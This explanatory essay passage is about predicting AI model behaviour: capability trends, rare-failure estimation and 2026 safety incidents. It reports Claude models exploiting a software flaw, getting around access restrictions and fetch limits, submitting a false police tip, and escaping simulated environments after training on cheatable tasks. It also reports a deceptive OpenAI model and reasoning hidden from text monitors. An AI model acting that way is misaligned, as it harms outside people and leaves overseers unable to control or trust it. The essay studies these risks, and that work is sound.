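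A trend can break because the process behind it changes. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have expected about half the progress that followed.

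METR's best-known trend concerns time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on mainly software tasks, and had reached up to 27 hours. At that rate they would grow about tenfold in a year. But the report's full title also includes the words "are getting harder to measure", referring to these capabilities. Placing a task on the scale requires finding out or estimating how long people take to do it, which gets expensive when they take several days.

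The trend also covers only some kinds of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Someone who knew only how quickly the models were improving at programming might have expected much better results.

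### Estimating what almost never happens

A model that performs well on average can still fail in rare cases. If it gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 requests, a test of 500 requests will turn up no harmful answers about 95 per cent of the time. At a million requests a day, users would get about 100 harmful answers.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much ordinary tests miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models whose weights are public. Llama-3.1-8B produced something harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave only its most probable answer, but did so at least once for 74 per cent when it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness.

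Ten thousand answers per request is too many for routine testing, so Angell and colleagues used a method called importance sampling:

1. They made an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, by adding a pattern to its internal activity that weakens its tendency to refuse.
2. They collected answers from the altered copy, and another model judged which were harmful.
3. They weighted each harmful answer by p/q, where p is the probability that the original model would write exactly that text and q is the probability that the altered copy would.
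4. They added up the weights and divided by the total number of answers.

For example, if 100 of 500 answers are harmful, and the original would have been 2,000 times less likely to write each of them, the estimate is 100/500 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched estimates from plain repetition while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could measure risks of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

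Each estimate applies to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the requests, with no attempt at trickery, and the risk sometimes changed enormously. For a question to Llama-3.1-8B about "the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes", the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million. For "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the worst of 25 rewordings, it was 28 per cent. A developer who had tested only the first version would have greatly underestimated the risk.

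Developers therefore also need to forecast how risky the worst of many untried requests will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* with a kind of scaling law. They measured the probability of a harmful answer for each test request, even when no harmful answer had appeared, then rescaled the ten highest results and fitted a line through them. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in requests has shrunk the exponent by a third. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the riskiest in 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

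Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. For requests about making dangerous substances, 86 per cent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. This is useful for deciding whether a model needs more safeguards, but a forecast of 1 per cent could still mean anything from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Most of their tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which can miss harmful answers that are worded differently. Angell and colleagues' method covers any wording that the judge classifies as harmful, but it requires access to the model's weights.

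Both methods depend on future requests resembling the test requests, and on somebody deciding in advance which behaviour to count. Angell and colleagues tested single answers to single questions. A model that works as an agent, browsing websites and running commands for hours, can do many more things that its developers never thought to look for.

### Two cases from 2026

OpenAI found one problem before release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI's safety overview of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had already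 described an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from use inside the company.

The tests let OpenAI predict how GPT-6.1 Astra might treat the public, and act on the prediction, but only after training. OpenAI had planned to release the model, so it presumably didn't expect this result when it chose the data and rewards.

Anthropic's case is less clear-cut, because some of the events happened during its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions its Claude models took on real websites, some run by American government agencies. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. The company judged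 that the cases had minimal effect. It has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Tests normally show what a model does before its actions have real consequences, but a test connected to the real internet can have consequences on the first run. People may also not notice the result right away. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police said it was unacceptable that detecting and reporting this took two months.

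Anthropic had already found more serious incidents in July, when it searched about 141,000 transcripts of past cybersecurity tests. In three cases, Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as severe.

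Some of this behaviour wasn't rare. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a test in which Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, a test of only five runs would show no such actions nearly a third of the time.

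Anthropic had foreseen the kind of thing that could go wrong in these incidents, but not which model would do it, in which test, or who would be affected. Its preliminary explanation was that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier reports on its models.

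Anthropic has since tried to learn more about the causes of bad behaviour by producing it on purpose. It trained a model on 80 real training tasks that it knew or suspected a model could cheat on, then tested the model in simulations where another language model generated the outside world's responses. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other simulated systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment supports a forecast that training on tasks that reward cheating makes dangerous behaviour more likely, but it isn't enough to predict a particular attack.

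### Could reading the model replace running it?

Interpretability researchers study a model's weights and internal activity as well as its answers. If they could reduce billions of weights to a short set of rules, they might foresee a model's behaviour as easily as someone who knows the rule of four foresees the stone game. For years, Anthropic's team aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact.

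*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into ordinary language is going better. Tools that do this underlie monitors that Anthropic already uses on its deployed models, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes a similar move away from full reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind.

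These monitors don't replace running the model, because the activity they read exists only while it runs. They could still provide very short-term foresight. If a model's activity revealed a plan to get around a restriction, a monitor might stop the model before it sent the command. According to Lindsey, this is becoming more important because developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write out, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. A developer who reads only the text may therefore miss the plan.

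To know in advance how a model will behave on every prompt, designers would need something closer to formal verification. Formal verification requires an exact statement of what the model must never do, but nobody has a mathematical definition of an unauthorised action that covers every website and every task. Even a complete explanation of the weights might be too long to use, like the proof about Los Alamos chess that lists 267 million positions.

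Knowledge of a model's internals can already reduce how many times the model has to be run. Angell and colleagues needed access to the internal activity to make their altered copy, which cut the number of answers they had to collect by a factor of 10 to 20, though they still had to collect hundreds for each request.
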